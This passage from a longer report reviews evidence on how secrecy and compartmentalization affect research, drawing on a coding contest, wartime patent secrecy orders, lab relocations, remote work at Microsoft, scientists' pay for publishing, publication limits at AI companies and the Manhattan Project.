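Changes in state law show how firms respond to the risk of leaks, but a programming contest comes closer to showing what researchers achieve when they can't see each other's results. For *"Open" disclosure of innovations, incentives and follow-on reuse* (2015), Boudreau and Lakhani recruited 733 members of TopCoder, a platform for such contests, to work for two weeks on a problem from Harvard Medical School. Each contestant had to write a program to identify the gene segments that made up each of 100,000 genetic sequences. An automatic test scored the programs on accuracy and speed, and contestants could keep submitting improved versions.

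The researchers ranked the contestants by skill, divided them in that order into sets of three, and randomly assigned one member of each set to each of three groups. In the open group, everyone could read the full code of any program as soon as its author submitted it. In the closed group, nobody could read anyone else's code until the two weeks were over, and contestants who talked to each other faced disqualification. The mixed group followed the closed rules for the first week and the open rules for the second.

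The open group produced the best program with far fewer attempts. The scores below are on a scale where that program got 100.

| Result | Closed | Mixed | Open |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who submitted a program | 46 | 43 | 33 |
| Programs submitted | 319 | 236 | 99 |
| Different approaches tried | 27 | 25 | 19 |
| Best final score | 71 | 83 | 100 |
| Final score at the 90th percentile | 47 | 61 | 94 |
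| Median final score | 13 | 24 | 11 |

### Why the open group did better with less work

Contestants put in less effort when others could see their code. In the open group, 14% submitted anything, compared with 19% of the closed group. Those who submitted reported working about 10 hours in the open group and 14 in the closed group. If the people who reported their hours were typical, the open group put in about 330 hours in total and the closed group about 650. Boudreau and Lakhani had expected a drop, because a programmer gains less from a good idea if rivals can copy it at once. But the prizes also differed, with half of the open group's prize money going to people whose earlier code the winners said they had used. The results therefore don't show how much of the drop came from visible code and how much from shared prizes.

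The number of programs submitted probably exaggerates the difference in effort. Contestants in the open group could learn by reading a program instead of testing one of their own. They also had a reason to hold back a good version from rivals. Research teams that have to share unfinished work might do the same.

Of the 33 people who submitted programs in the open group, 30 looked at other people's code, opening about 34 programs each on average. Most of this reading happened in the first week. After that, their scores tended to rise together, while scores in the closed group went up and down with little pattern.

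Three experts measured variety by identifying ten basic techniques in the programs and counting each combination as a separate approach. The open group tried about 30% fewer approaches than the closed group, but it chose better ones. Every program from the open group used an approach that ranked in the top half by the best score anyone had reached with it. People in the closed group put considerable effort into weaker approaches. They could see on a public scoreboard that others were doing better, but they couldn't see how those people were doing it.

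Closed work also drew more participants, who tried more ideas, and its median program scored slightly higher. On another problem, the extra variety might have turned up an approach that the open group would have missed, which is why some argue that silos preserve useful variety. Boudreau and Lakhani caution that the open group's better result may not hold elsewhere. They suggest open work where people already know roughly which approach is right, and closed work where wide experimentation is more valuable.

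An organization usually cares more about its best program than its median one, because everyone can use the best one unless secrecy rules prevent it. By that standard, the open group clearly did better. The mixed group tried nearly as many approaches as the closed group, and its best score was higher. A laboratory could copy the mixed group's approach by letting teams start independently and compare results later, though a single trial is weak evidence for doing so.

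### How closely the contest resembles a laboratory

Each group went through the contest only once, so luck could explain part of the difference. One excellent program early on would have helped everyone in the open group, but only its author in the closed group. The mixed group fell between the other two on most measures, which makes pure luck a less likely explanation.

Contestants were also competing with each other for prizes and could drop out. A firm pays its researchers whether or not a colleague uses their ideas, and the researchers usually can't decline a project. Sharing should therefore reduce effort less in a firm, although it could still reduce it if promotion depends on who gets the credit.

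The scoreboard showed everyone in the closed group the best score so far and how far behind they were, information that a strictly compartmentalized laboratory would withhold. Without it, the group might have stuck with weak approaches for even longer.

But code is unusually easy to reuse. A contestant could open a rival's program with one click and build on it. A chemist who reads about another team's method may need weeks to reproduce it, so the chemist would benefit more slowly.

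### What happened when the government hid inventions

A two-week contest is too short to show whether secrecy has lasting effects. *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (Gross, 2022) looks for them in Second World War records. From July 1940, the US Patent Office could order an inventor to keep an invention secret and suspend the patent application for as long as officials thought necessary. Anyone who broke an order could lose the patent and, from 1941, go to prison for up to two years. The office issued more than 11,000 orders, covering about one in 25 applications, on subjects such as radar, cryptography and synthetic materials. It lifted nearly all of them together in November 1945.

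The procedure favored secrecy. Officials from four agencies could review an application, and any one of them could get an order by requesting it, but all four had to agree before the office could lift it. In 1945 an official wrote of a natural tendency to "play it safe" and leave orders in place. A company's access restrictions could build up in the same way if any department can restrict a document but several must agree to release it.

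Firms moved away from the fields where they had received secrecy orders. Gross studied firms that had patented in a field before the war and received at least one order there, and compared them by the share of their wartime applications in that field that officials made secret. Firms whose applications there were all made secret were 25 to 30 percentage points less likely to patent in the field after the war than their earlier record would otherwise suggest. The gap lasted through 1960. For firms with fewer than 20 prewar patents, it was between 40 and 67 points.

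Firms that did research under government contract showed no detectable change. They had a customer for secret work, while other firms could be left with an invention they could neither patent nor sell. An American secrecy order also prohibited National Cash Register from pursuing a patent application in Britain, so the company risked losing its patent rights there.

Firms may have stayed away for so long because moving back was expensive. A company that has hired new specialists and bought new equipment may not return to its old field when a secrecy order ends. Congress also passed a peacetime secrecy law in 1951, so the risk of another order remained.

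As with the studies of state law, a fall in patents could mean that firms kept inventing but stopped applying. Gross thinks they did less research, because small firms reacted most. Png's work suggests that large firms would have reacted more if firms had only switched from patents to secrecy. Gross's inference is reasonable but indirect.

The orders also seem to have kept products off the market. Gross searched the catalogs of the chemical company Du Pont for 572 chemical terms that first appeared in the titles of patents filed during the war. A catalog typically included about 10% of the terms from ordinary patents, but the 1944 and 1946 editions included almost none of those from secret patents. The 1949 edition showed no significant difference between the two groups. This evidence comes from one company, and other firms may have sold products that did the same job.

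### Did other inventors lose ideas they could have built on?

The evidence on later inventions is more relevant to internal secrecy. Gross counted how often later patents cited the secret ones, and compared secret inventions from different years to see what a longer period of secrecy did. Most secrecy orders ended together, so an invention from 1940 had usually stayed secret for years and one from 1945 only for months. A simple comparison with ordinary patents would have been misleading, because officials had picked out important inventions, which later patents cited more than one and a half times as often as typical ones.

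Among firms without government research contracts, longer secrecy led to fewer citations. Gross found that, relative to ordinary patents from the same field and year, secret patents from 1945 were about 13 percentage points more likely to receive at least one citation than those from 1940, which stayed secret longer. The gap is substantial, given that 86% of patents from these firms and inventors received at least one citation.

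The loss showed up in citations by others but not in the owner's citations of its own patents, presumably because the owner already knew about the invention. But in a compartmentalized firm, colleagues on other teams may know as little about an invention as outsiders did during the war. The firm could lose follow-on work that a wartime patent owner would have kept.

The missing citations were mainly from patents filed three or four years later, and the gap then faded, so inventors seem to have built on the hidden work eventually, but late. A country with decades to use an invention may be able to tolerate such a delay, but the delay would do more harm to a firm whose lead over its rivals is only a year or two.

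Longer secrecy had no detectable effect on citations of government contractors' patents. Contractors could ask permission to show a secret invention to people they could vouch for, such as military suppliers. This sharing may have prevented some of the loss, but contractors differed from other firms in too many ways to be sure.

The policy appears to have kept the inventions out of print. Gross traced 1,143 terms that were new to patent titles during the war, using the text of other patents and books scanned by Google. Until 1945, terms from secret patents did not spread any faster than terms from other patents. Once the orders ended, use of the terms from secret patents jumped. This is good evidence that the orders limited publication, though other wartime security measures may have contributed. It is only weak evidence that the orders prevented theft, because a foreign spy could have copied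 a design without anything about it appearing in print.

It is also unclear how much invention the country lost overall. The fields with the most secrecy orders grew quickly both before and after the war, and there is no good comparison group to show how fast they would have grown without the orders.

We probably can't learn much about internal secrecy from the firms' retreat from whole fields, because a firm under a wartime order could lose both the patent and the market. A company that restricts what its own staff can see can still sell the product, so it has no similar reason to give up the research.

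### When people lose contact for other reasons

Researchers can also lose sight of each other's work without any secrecy. During 17 years of asbestos removal at the Jussieu campus in Paris, laboratories had to move, often at short notice and with little say over where they went. Catalini (2018), in *Microgeography and the Direction of Inventive Activity*, used 39,527 publications to study what happened to collaboration between the laboratories. The moves brought 383 pairs of laboratories into the same building and separated 248 pairs.

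Laboratories that came to share a building were 3.5 times as likely to publish together. Joint papers were rare to begin with, with only 0.4% of pairs writing one in a given year. The increase took at least two years to appear and came mostly from pairs that had worked on different topics and read different literature. These scientists were unlikely to meet at conferences, so they depended more on meeting in the building. Catalini also cites an experiment at one university in which spending just 90 minutes in the same room, sharing information, made two scientists 75% more likely to apply for a grant together.

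Separation had no significant effect on whether former neighbors published together. In the newsletter *What's New Under the Sun*, Clancy uses the Paris moves to argue that being close matters a lot for starting a working relationship but much less for keeping it going. That may be too optimistic, because one of Catalini's estimates is that pairs wrote about a third fewer joint papers after separation, although this could be chance. The quality of their work also fell. In years when separated pairs did publish together, they produced about 0.34 fewer papers in the most-cited quarter of their field. Their research topics also became less similar.

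If a laboratory introduces compartments after years of openness, the damage may take time to appear. Existing staff already know whom to ask and may find permitted ways to keep in touch, but new staff never form those contacts. A manager who checks after six months could conclude that the restrictions are harmless, when the laboratory is still relying on relationships formed before they were introduced.

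The Paris laboratories were not moved at random. If they had arranged to move next to their favorite partners, collaboration would have started rising before they became neighbors, but it did not. The evidence on quality comes from relatively few joint papers and leaves out projects that the scientists abandoned before publication.

In spring 2020, Microsoft sent nearly all its American staff home because of the pandemic. *The Effects of Remote Work* (Holtz, 2021) summarizes a study by Holtz, Longqi Yang and other colleagues with a much larger sample. It followed 61,182 of these employees through records of emails, meetings, messages and calls. About 18% of employees had already worked from home before the pandemic. The researchers used changes in this group's behavior to estimate the effect of the pandemic itself, so that they could subtract it from the changes among staff who had just left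 the office.

The company's internal network became more siloed. According to *The Future of Information Work*, a later article on the same research, remote work cut the share of collaboration time that people spent with other business groups by 26%. It reduced the number of bridging ties, which connect otherwise separate circles of colleagues, by only 9%, but cut the share of time people spent on them by 41%. People stayed in contact with most of these colleagues but talked to them less, so counting contacts alone would have missed most of the change.

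Employees also added and dropped fewer contacts, and spent a smaller share of their time with people they knew less well. Earlier research suggests that such people are an important source of new information. But the Microsoft study measured communication, not discoveries, and the researchers did not determine how the change affected productivity and innovation. They also excluded teams that routinely handled particularly sensitive data, though those teams' experience would have been the most relevant to secrecy.

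### What carries over to secrecy inside an organization

The Paris scientists could still telephone each other, and Microsoft's staff could still message anyone. A need-to-know rule may forbid that contact, so secrecy should do more harm than distance for the people and subjects it covers. But a firm can keep one method secret and let its researchers discuss everything else, whereas remote work affected contact on every subject. A narrow rule might therefore do less damage than an office move, while a broad one might do considerably more.

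Managers can also make up for some of what their staff cannot see. A research director with access to every team's results can tell one team to drop an approach that has failed elsewhere, without revealing the other team's method. Nobody did this for the closed group in the programming contest, and it would have been demanding. Contestants in the open group chose what to read, and those who submitted programs opened other people's code more than 1,000 times. To make those choices instead, a director would have had to judge, within two weeks, which of 99 programs might help each of 33 people. Directors can probably pass on the main results, but they will miss details whose value only the person doing the work would recognize.

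People waste less effort on weak approaches when they can see what has worked for others. Of the findings here, this is the most likely to carry over to other settings. It doesn't depend on prizes or patents, and it should hold wherever teams work on similar problems and can reuse each other's results. It matters less for teams whose work has little in common.

The closed group's best score was 29% lower than the open group's, but secrecy wouldn't necessarily reduce research output by the same amount elsewhere. The last few points might be very valuable to one organization and worthless to another. The contest also stopped after two weeks, and the closed group might have matched the open group's score in a third week. In that case, secrecy would have delayed the group by a week without making its final program worse.

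An organization with several teams working on similar problems could measure how much secrecy slows its research. It could randomly choose which teams may read each other's results, then compare how long each team takes to reach the same target. Managers could weigh the delay, in weeks, against the lead they are trying to protect.

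## How do secrecy and publication limits affect hiring, pay and morale?

Boudreau and Lakhani recruited their programmers before assigning them to open or closed rules, so the assigned rules could not affect who was recruited. In the job market, researchers can often find out in advance whether an employer will let them publish, and can go elsewhere if it won't. Secrecy can therefore make an organization lose good staff, or pay more to attract them, even if it doesn't slow down the people who join.

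### Why scientists want to publish

Academic researchers get credit for being the first to make a discovery, but only if they make it public. They don't own the result afterwards, but they gain a reputation, a better chance of a job at a prestigious institution, and money for further research. Stern (1999), in *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?*, argues that this system works only if scientists have a "taste" for science, meaning that they care about such rewards. Scientists with this taste should also value the freedom to choose their own projects and stay with them for years.

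Scientists may want to publish for different reasons, and the reason matters to an employer. Sauermann and Roach, in *The Price of Silence*, point out that someone who wants to advance science may accept lower pay for as long as she can publish. Someone who publishes mainly to impress other employers may accept lower pay now, then use the papers to get a raise or a job at a rival. A firm might satisfy a scientist who wants recognition by letting her patent her work, but not one who wants everyone to be able to use it.

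Firms can benefit from allowing publication because researchers who take part in open science may hear about new discoveries earlier and in more detail, which makes them more productive. If the firm shares that gain with them, their pay could rise. It is therefore unclear from economic theory alone whether firms that allow publication will pay scientists less or more than firms that forbid it.

### What biologists gave up for the freedom to publish

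To measure how publication limits affect pay, Stern compared different job offers made to the same person. Comparing salaries at open and closed firms would be misleading, because firms that allow publication tend to employ better scientists, who would be well paid anywhere. If a biologist has one offer that allows publishing and another that doesn't, her ability can't explain the difference in pay.

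Between June 1998 and June 1999 he surveyed biologists with doctorates who were looking for permanent research jobs, most of them before they had started work. After he excluded non-research jobs and people with only one offer, he had 66 biologists with 166 offers. The average salary offered was a little over $60,000.

Offers that allowed publishing paid about 25% less than offers to the same scientist that did not. A biologist offered $60,000 by a firm that let her publish could expect about $79,000 from one that did not. The difference disappeared when Stern compared offers without accounting for who received them, as one would expect if better scientists received both higher salaries and the freedom to publish.

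Of the 53 biologists who ranked their offers, only 16 ranked the best-paid job highest for freedom to choose projects. Jobs with stronger incentives to publish also paid less. Stern accounted for bonuses, stock options and promotion prospects, so other compensation probably doesn't fully explain the lower salaries.

The 25% figure is uncertain, though the direction of the effect is better supported. More than nine in ten offers allowed publishing, and Stern had usable salary data on only 123 offers, so the estimate depends on at most about a dozen jobs that did not allow it. Those jobs may have had other drawbacks, such as duller work, that the survey did not measure. When Stern excluded university jobs, the gap shrank and became only marginally significant. The 2004 journal version of *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* also reports lower pay for more open jobs, including outside universities.

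### Many scientists would give up publishing for nothing

Averages can hide large differences in how much scientists value publishing. Sauermann and Roach (2014), in *Not all scientists pay to be scientists*, surveyed more than 1,900 doctoral candidates in science and engineering who were about to look for work. Some would not give up publishing at almost any price, but over a third of those most likely to go into industrial research would give it up for free. Sauermann and Roach had earlier asked 1,400 junior life scientists what salary each would need to accept jobs that differed only in the chance to publish, and some seemed to regard publishing as a burden.

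The cost of forbidding publication then depends on how many researchers a firm needs. Suppose ten equally good candidates are available. Four don't care about publishing, five would want 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 60% more pay to give it up, and one would refuse at any salary. A firm that needs four researchers can forbid publication and pay nothing extra. A firm that needs eight has to hire the candidate who wants 40% more. If it pays everyone the same, its salary bill rises by 40%. If it negotiates with each person separately, the bill rises by only 12.5%, but it has to find out the least each would accept.

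A secretive company among many open ones can hire the researchers who don't mind secrecy. If most of its competitors also stop publishing, they will all be looking for those researchers, and the extra pay for accepting secrecy should go up. But researchers who do mind will then have fewer open employers to go to, which weakens their bargaining position.

Forbidding publication may do the most harm when a firm tries to hire the best researchers. Sauermann and Roach found that people who thought highly of their own ability, or who trained at top institutions, wanted more money to give up publishing. They also wanted higher pay than other candidates when they could publish. A firm that recruits only people who don't care about publishing may save money but end up with weaker researchers. Sauermann and Roach conclude that firms are unlikely to recruit top scientists without letting them publish.

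These results seem to conflict with Stern's. Closed jobs were rare in his survey, so the few firms offering them should have been able to find biologists who would take them without extra pay. Perhaps those firms wanted the ablest candidates, or could not tell who was indifferent to publishing. Many of Stern's biologists had also spent years in university research posts after their doctorates, and such posts probably attract people who like publishing. Finally, Stern recorded real job offers, while Sauermann and Roach asked people about hypothetical ones, and it is easy to say you would give up publishing when no employer is asking you to.

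### Drug companies that rewarded publication

Some firms reward their scientists for publishing. *Absorptive Capacity, Coauthoring Behavior, and the Organization of Research in Drug Discovery* (Cockburn and Henderson, 1998) describes pharmaceutical companies that gave scientists incentives to publish and did their own basic research, so that they could use publicly funded science. Some also kept close ties with outside researchers, which Cockburn and Henderson measured by counting the papers that company scientists coauthored with publicly funded scientists.

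Cockburn and Henderson (1997) found in *Public-Private Interaction and the Productivity of Pharmaceutical Research* that companies with closer ties to outside researchers got more important patents per research dollar. This is a correlation, and companies with good scientists would probably have both more outside co-authors and more important patents whatever their publication policy.

Earlier work by the same two economists linked incentives to publish with about 40% higher research productivity. Stern shows how lower pay could produce part of this correlation. If open firms pay their researchers 20% less, and salaries make up two thirds of research spending, an open firm saves about 13% of its budget and can employ roughly 15% more scientists of the same quality. It will look more productive per dollar even if its scientists learn nothing from publishing. On these assumptions, lower pay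 could account for more than a third of the 40%, and better recruits for some of the rest.

Which explanation is right may not matter much to an organization deciding whether to forbid publication. With a ban, it could lose the cheaper labor, the better recruits and the contact with outside research all at once.

### What firms gain when outsiders build on their work

A firm that publishes also gets other people to work on its problems for free. In 1986 two IBM researchers discovered a material that conducts electricity without resistance at unusually high temperatures. In *Bread Upon the Waters*, Shvadron (2025) counts 16 IBM patents that cite their paper and estimates that these were worth $146 million to the company. Another 563 IBM patents, worth about $1.9 billion, cite later research by outsiders that built on the paper. IBM might have made some of these inventions anyway, but it could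 hardly have done all the outside research itself.

IBM's paper was exceptional, so Shvadron also studied about 156,000 papers that American public companies published between 1990 and 2012. Promising discoveries attract both outside researchers and more investment by the firm. To separate the two, he used the way journals group papers into issues. Before researchers read journals online, an issue with a paper by a famous author drew more readers, and some of them noticed the other papers too. Papers shared an issue with a famous author largely by luck, so the extra attention they received had little to do with their quality.

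When outside research building on a company's paper doubled, the chance that the paper's company authors would patent something at least five years later rose from about 30% to 37%. Their chance of still publishing for the firm ten years later rose from 25% to about 33%. The second result is surprising because a well-known paper also helps rivals find its authors and make them offers. Shvadron suggests that outside interest makes the work more productive and helps managers see which researchers are worth keeping.

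The retention figures count a researcher who stayed at the firm but stopped publishing as having left, so outside attention may have encouraged people to keep writing papers rather than to stay. Without the journal-issue method, the link between retention and follow-on research was much weaker, at about half a percentage point for each doubling of the research. Shvadron argues that the method picks up readers who came across a paper by chance and put it to unexpected uses, which may be especially valuable. If so, the typical effect of being read is smaller than the headline figures.

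The study also compares published papers with other published papers, so it shows what a firm gains when more people build on its work but provides little evidence about what the firm would have gained by keeping the work secret. The gains are also slow to arrive, since a firm's patents that drew on outside follow-on research came at least eight years after the original paper on average. A firm with a short lead may reasonably care more about what its rivals will learn soon.

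### Stress and a sense of purpose

Pay and publication matter most when people decide whether to take a job. Once hired, they also have to keep secrets. *Secrets at work* (Slepian, Anicich and Halevy, 2024) reports five main studies and two supplementary ones, with 12,211 participants in all, on how this affects people. It proposes that secrecy causes stress by isolating people and gives them a sense of meaning by conferring status.

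In one experiment, 771 full-time employees read an advertisement for a job such as software engineer or paralegal, always at the same salary. Half of the advertisements said the job involved highly confidential information and required a non-disclosure agreement. People who read those expected to feel more isolated in the job, by about 0.4 points on a seven-point scale, but they also expected about 0.4 points more status and a quarter of a point more meaning. They expected no more stress. Secrecy can therefore make a job more attractive to some applicants, at least before they start work.

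The researchers used a 2016 survey of American federal employees to study people who already kept secrets at work. Of the 8,419 employees in the sample, 35% had jobs that involved national security secrets or had recently been asked by their agency to sign a non-disclosure agreement. They reported slightly more stress and slightly more meaning than colleagues in the same agency. On a five-point scale, the difference was about 0.06 points for stress and 0.13 for meaning, or 0.07 for meaning after adjusting for factors such as rank and length of service. Job satisfaction showed no consistent difference.

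These effects are too small for a manager to notice. Based on the study's estimates, the extra stress would lower job satisfaction by about 0.02 points on a five-point scale, and the extra meaning would raise it by 0.05 to 0.08. People who hate keeping secrets may have avoided these jobs or left them before the survey, which would make secrecy look easier to live with than it is for the average person.

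In another experiment, Slepian and colleagues asked 460 employees to think of a real secret. One group described a secret they had to keep only from people outside the organization, and a second described one they also had to keep from some coworkers. A third group thought of a coworker's personal secret.

| Average score | Kept from outsiders only | Also kept from some colleagues | A coworker's own secret |
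|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation | 2.34 | 2.78 | 1.96 |
| Status | 2.69 | 2.79 | 2.23 |
| Stress | 2.82 | 2.82 | 2.31 |
| Meaning | 3.15 | 2.96 | 2.30 |

Keeping a secret from colleagues as well as outsiders made people feel more isolated than keeping it only from outsiders, but it did not significantly increase their sense of status or meaning. If this result holds up, a firm can get most of the psychological benefit of secrecy by keeping its work from outsiders, and secrecy between its own teams makes employees lonelier but no prouder. However, the comparison was exploratory, and people chose which secret to describe, so the two kinds of secret may have differed in other ways.

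Social engagement at work may ease the stress of secrecy. Federal employees who were more socially engaged at work reported less stress if their jobs required secrecy, but there was no such link among other employees. A firm might do well to give people on a secret project colleagues on the project to talk to, instead of having each person keep a separate piece secret alone.

### Being shut out

These studies are about people who keep secrets, but in a compartmentalized organization most people are shut out of most projects. Hannah's interviews are more informative about those who are shut out, since he found that employees more familiar with access restrictions felt less obligation.

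An employee who feels shut out may be just as productive but more careless with what she knows, which would undo some of the protection the restrictions were meant to provide. In the earlier example, 39 people know a secret, and each has a 0.1% chance of leaking it in a year. Suppose the firm cuts the list to 30. If resentment over this and other restrictions raises the risk from each remaining person to 0.13%, the total risk stays at about 3.9%, and nine people have lost information they could have used.

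Nobody has measured whether resentment has an effect that large. Hannah recorded how obliged people felt, not whether they leaked anything, and the causation could run the other way if managers restrict access where they already distrust staff. Still, his results are fairly consistent with those of Slepian and colleagues. People seem to accept the burden of keeping a secret when the organization has trusted them with it. A firm that replaces some access restrictions with logging and marking rules could gain loyalty and share more knowledge, but more people would know its secrets.

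### Publication limits at AI companies

The evidence on hiring makes it more likely that recruiting academics was the reason Apple let its AI researchers publish in 2016. Sauermann and Roach would expect a professor such as Russ Salakhutdinov to demand the most extra pay in return for not publishing. Letting a few senior people publish may also have cost Apple less than raising everyone's pay.

Google has since become more restrictive. The Washington Post reported in 2023 that Jeff Dean, who led the company's AI research, had told staff that Google would share papers only after turning the work into products. In 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind, the company's main AI laboratory, had made its review of papers stricter and introduced a six-month wait for "strategic" papers on generative AI, the technology behind chatbots and image generators. DeepMind still publishes a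 great deal, so the limit applies only to certain subjects.

Scientific credit goes to whoever publishes first, so if another laboratory releases the same idea in the fourth month of a six-month delay, the DeepMind researcher gets little recognition for having had it earlier. The faster a field moves, the more likely rivals are to find the idea themselves, so a delay harms the researcher more and protects the company for less time.

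Publication limits can also make it harder for a company to judge its own staff. Shvadron cites a former employee of Google Brain, a research group that later became part of DeepMind, who wrote in 2023 that Google had for some time tied researchers' promotions to recognition from outside the company. The former employee said that even promotion committees that included senior researchers had limited ability to judge the quality of scientific work. A company that stops publishing needs another way to judge its researchers' work, and that method may reward people who are good at impressing their managers.

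Some researchers have said that limits on publishing contributed to their leaving. Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who left OpenAI in October 2024, said one of his reasons was the difficulty of publishing on everything he considered important. A former DeepMind researcher told the Financial Times in 2025 that being unable to publish is a career killer. Later that year, Wired reported that the economist Tom Cunningham had left OpenAI after telling colleagues that its economic research team was torn between rigorous analysis and advocacy for the company. OpenAI disputes that its research has become advocacy.

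Cunningham's complaint was more about the company's image than its secrets, and the Financial Times also described DeepMind as reluctant to publish results that made its models look bad. Such limits can drive researchers away without protecting any of a company's lead. Departures over papers that an AI lab held back to avoid embarrassment therefore shouldn't be counted among the losses caused by its security.

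A few departures also can't show how common the problem is. People usually leave for several reasons, and disagreement over publishing is more respectable to cite in public than money or a quarrel with a manager. Others may have left over publication limits without saying so, especially if they had signed agreements not to criticize the company.

### Why closed labs can still recruit

AI companies that publish little about their best models have had no obvious trouble finding staff, partly because they can pay so much. In June 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that Meta had offered some of his employees signing bonuses of $100 million. Even at Stern's 25%, a hypothetical lab with 500 researchers paid an average of $1 million each would spend an extra $125 million a year to make up for a ban on publishing, which could be small next to its spending on computers.

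Labs can also offer things that universities can't, above all enormous computing power and access to models that nobody outside has seen. These can appeal to researchers with what Stern calls a taste for science, which includes interest in the work itself. A researcher who mainly wants to find out how the most advanced systems behave may learn more at a secretive lab than at an open university, even if she can't tell anyone what she found. But this access doesn't make up for the secrecy if a researcher wants to contribute to public knowledge.

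Staff retention figures give some support to this view. The venture capital firm SignalFire reported in 2025 that Anthropic still employed 80% of its staff two years after hiring them, compared with 78% at Google DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. Meta was then the most open of the four with its models, letting outsiders download the weights of its main ones, so openness clearly wasn't enough to keep people. But the companies differed in many other ways, and most of the DeepMind staff in these figures joined before it introduced the stricter rules that the Financial Times described.

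Retention figures also leave out people who never applied, such as a professor who stays at a university because she wants to publish, or a student who chooses another field. The labs may have many talented people and still be missing some who would have been better. If Sauermann and Roach's findings carry over to AI, those people are more likely to be among the most capable researchers. But the most capable researchers may also have the most to gain from the labs' large supply of computing power.

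Secrecy probably hurts junior researchers more than famous ones. Everyone in the field knows roughly what a leading scientist has done, and rivals can ask former colleagues about her. A new graduate who spends three years on secret work has much less to show an employer who doesn't know her team. This could help the lab keep her for a while, since competitors can't easily see how good she is.

A lab can reduce these losses by withholding only some of its research. It could keep its training methods secret and still publish work on safety or on how models behave, so that researchers have some public work to their name. It can also let colleagues see and criticize results that it won't release, which gives researchers some recognition from the experts best placed to judge the work. Strict restrictions between teams would remove that recognition too, leaving researchers with no public reputation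 and little reputation inside the lab.

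## Did compartmentalization slow the Manhattan Project?

The Manhattan Project, the American program that built the atomic bomb during the Second World War, is the best-known case of strict restrictions on sharing information between research teams. According to *Open Secrecy and Social Capital in Technological Innovation* (Borpujari, 2021), it involved more than 600,000 people in all and cost over $2 billion. General Leslie Groves took charge in September 1942, and the main work soon moved to three secret sites. Oak Ridge, Tennessee, enriched uranium by separating out uranium-235, the rare form that a bomb needs. Hanford, Washington, made plutonium, the other possible bomb material. Los Alamos, New Mexico, designed the bombs under the physicist Robert Oppenheimer.

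The Nuclear Museum describes Groves as the only person who knew about the entire project. Nobody could travel between sites without his permission, and workers could discuss their jobs only with designated supervisors.

Colored badges showed how much each person on a site was allowed to know. Senior physicists and military staff wore white badges and knew that the aim was a bomb. Construction workers and machine operators wore red or blue badges, and most did not know this. Even teams with the same badge color had to keep their work secret from each other. At Oak Ridge, almost 5,000 people ran the machines that separated uranium, day and night, without knowing why. One woman in a laundry there held uniforms up to an instrument all day and sent back any that made it click. The project probably lost no output by keeping her uninformed, but she had no way to judge whether the work was dangerous.

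### The exception at Los Alamos

Oppenheimer suggested a central bomb laboratory to Groves in October 1942. He later testified that he had wanted a place where people could talk freely and where theory and experiment could affect each other, without the "waste and frustration and error" of compartmentalized studies. Scientists, used to exchanging ideas, rebelled against Groves's rules. Oppenheimer insisted on weekly colloquia where they could hear about each other's work. New arrivals with white badges also received the *Los Alamos Primer*, a summary of the design ideas and calculations so far.

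The Army let scientists at Los Alamos share information more freely with each other, and in return they accepted a good deal of isolation, which made it harder for secrets to get out. One fence surrounded the whole settlement and a second surrounded the laboratories. Censors read the mail, and staff normally could not visit the other sites.

Not everyone at Los Alamos had that freedom. Technicians and machinists could not attend the colloquia. The Special Engineer Detachment, a unit of soldiers with technical skills, had more than a thousand members there, and even its commander did not know what the laboratory was for. One of the scientists recalled him loudly calling them draft dodgers.

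### Groves's defense and Szilard's 18 months

Isegoria's blog post *We made certain that each member of the project thoroughly understood his* (2025) reprints passages from Groves's memoir, *Now It Can Be Told*. Groves wrote that he wanted people to understand their own part thoroughly, "that, and nothing more." Elsewhere in the memoir he argued that this rule improved efficiency as well as security, because it made people "stick to their knitting" instead of satisfying their curiosity. The rule also meant that a spy or a careless talker could give away only one piece of the project.

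Groves was probably right about most of the workforce. Goldberg (1995), in *Groves and the Scientists*, points out that Groves saw the scientists' work as crucial but only one of many critical components. Knowing about plutonium would not have helped a construction crew at Hanford pour concrete faster.

The physicist Leo Szilard had urged American scientists to keep their nuclear research secret before the government required it. But in December 1945 he told a Senate committee that a narrow security policy had delayed the bomb by 18 months and so prevented its use against Germany. His main example was that scientists had been slow to realize they could separate enough uranium-235 for a bomb, because the facts they needed were split between compartments.

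That failure dates from 1940 and 1941, before Groves took over, and there is some independent evidence for it. British scientists had shared their encouraging results with the American government, but when the physicist Mark Oliphant visited in the summer of 1941, he found that the chairman of the American uranium committee had locked the British reports in his safe and the other members had not seen them. Borpujari dates the first British visit to September 1940, so this episode delayed the project by less than a year, even if the Americans would have acted at once.

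Szilard's point about Germany doesn't depend on the full 18 months. The United States dropped its first atomic bomb on August 6, 1945, about three months after Germany surrendered, so a delay of little more than three months would have been enough to keep the bomb out of the war in Europe.

Better communication between physicists would have brought that date forward only if it had produced bomb material sooner. Lewis (2021), in *Trinity by the Numbers*, a history of computing at Los Alamos, notes that the project was likely to have enough uranium for only one bomb by the summer of 1945. The work on enrichment therefore provides stronger support for Szilard's view.

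The physicist Philip Abelson had developed a working method of enriching uranium for the Navy, which hoped to power submarines with the uranium. Secrecy rules separated his work from the Army's Manhattan Project, and he complained that he could not get its results. He learned through contacts that the project's own enrichment methods were in trouble. He then met a man who was going to Los Alamos in the balcony of a Washington theater and told him about the Navy method. The news reached Oppenheimer, and the project added Abelson's method as a first stage before its own.

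Groves, who defended the compartmentalization rules, later said that one of his greatest regrets about the project was the delay in seeing that the uranium enrichment methods could be combined. These methods produced enriched uranium, which the project was short of. But he was regretting that nobody had thought of the idea in time, and more contact with the Navy might not have produced it any sooner. He also did not say how many months the delay lasted.

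Neither man was a neutral witness. In an interview published by the Nuclear Museum, Groves recalled that James Conant, one of the project's senior administrators, had warned him that Szilard wanted scientists to run the project and would bitterly oppose him. When Szilard testified, the Senate committee was working out who should control atomic energy after the war. Secrecy very likely caused some delay, but the 18-month figure looks like Szilard's guess.

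### The computing group that learned what its numbers meant

Richard Feynman's *Los Alamos From Below* gives the most famous account of how compartmentalization affected people's work. Los Alamos needed to simulate implosion, in which ordinary explosives squeeze a ball of plutonium until it can sustain a chain reaction. Young soldiers from the Special Engineer Detachment did the arithmetic by running punched cards through IBM accounting machines, but nobody had told them what the numbers were for. Feynman, who took over the group when the work was going slowly, asked Oppenheimer to get the security officers' permission for him to tell them.

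Feynman described the result as a "complete transformation." The soldiers began to work at night without supervision and to invent better procedures. They had finished three problems in nine months, and they then finished nine in three months. That is nine times as fast, though Feynman called it nearly ten.

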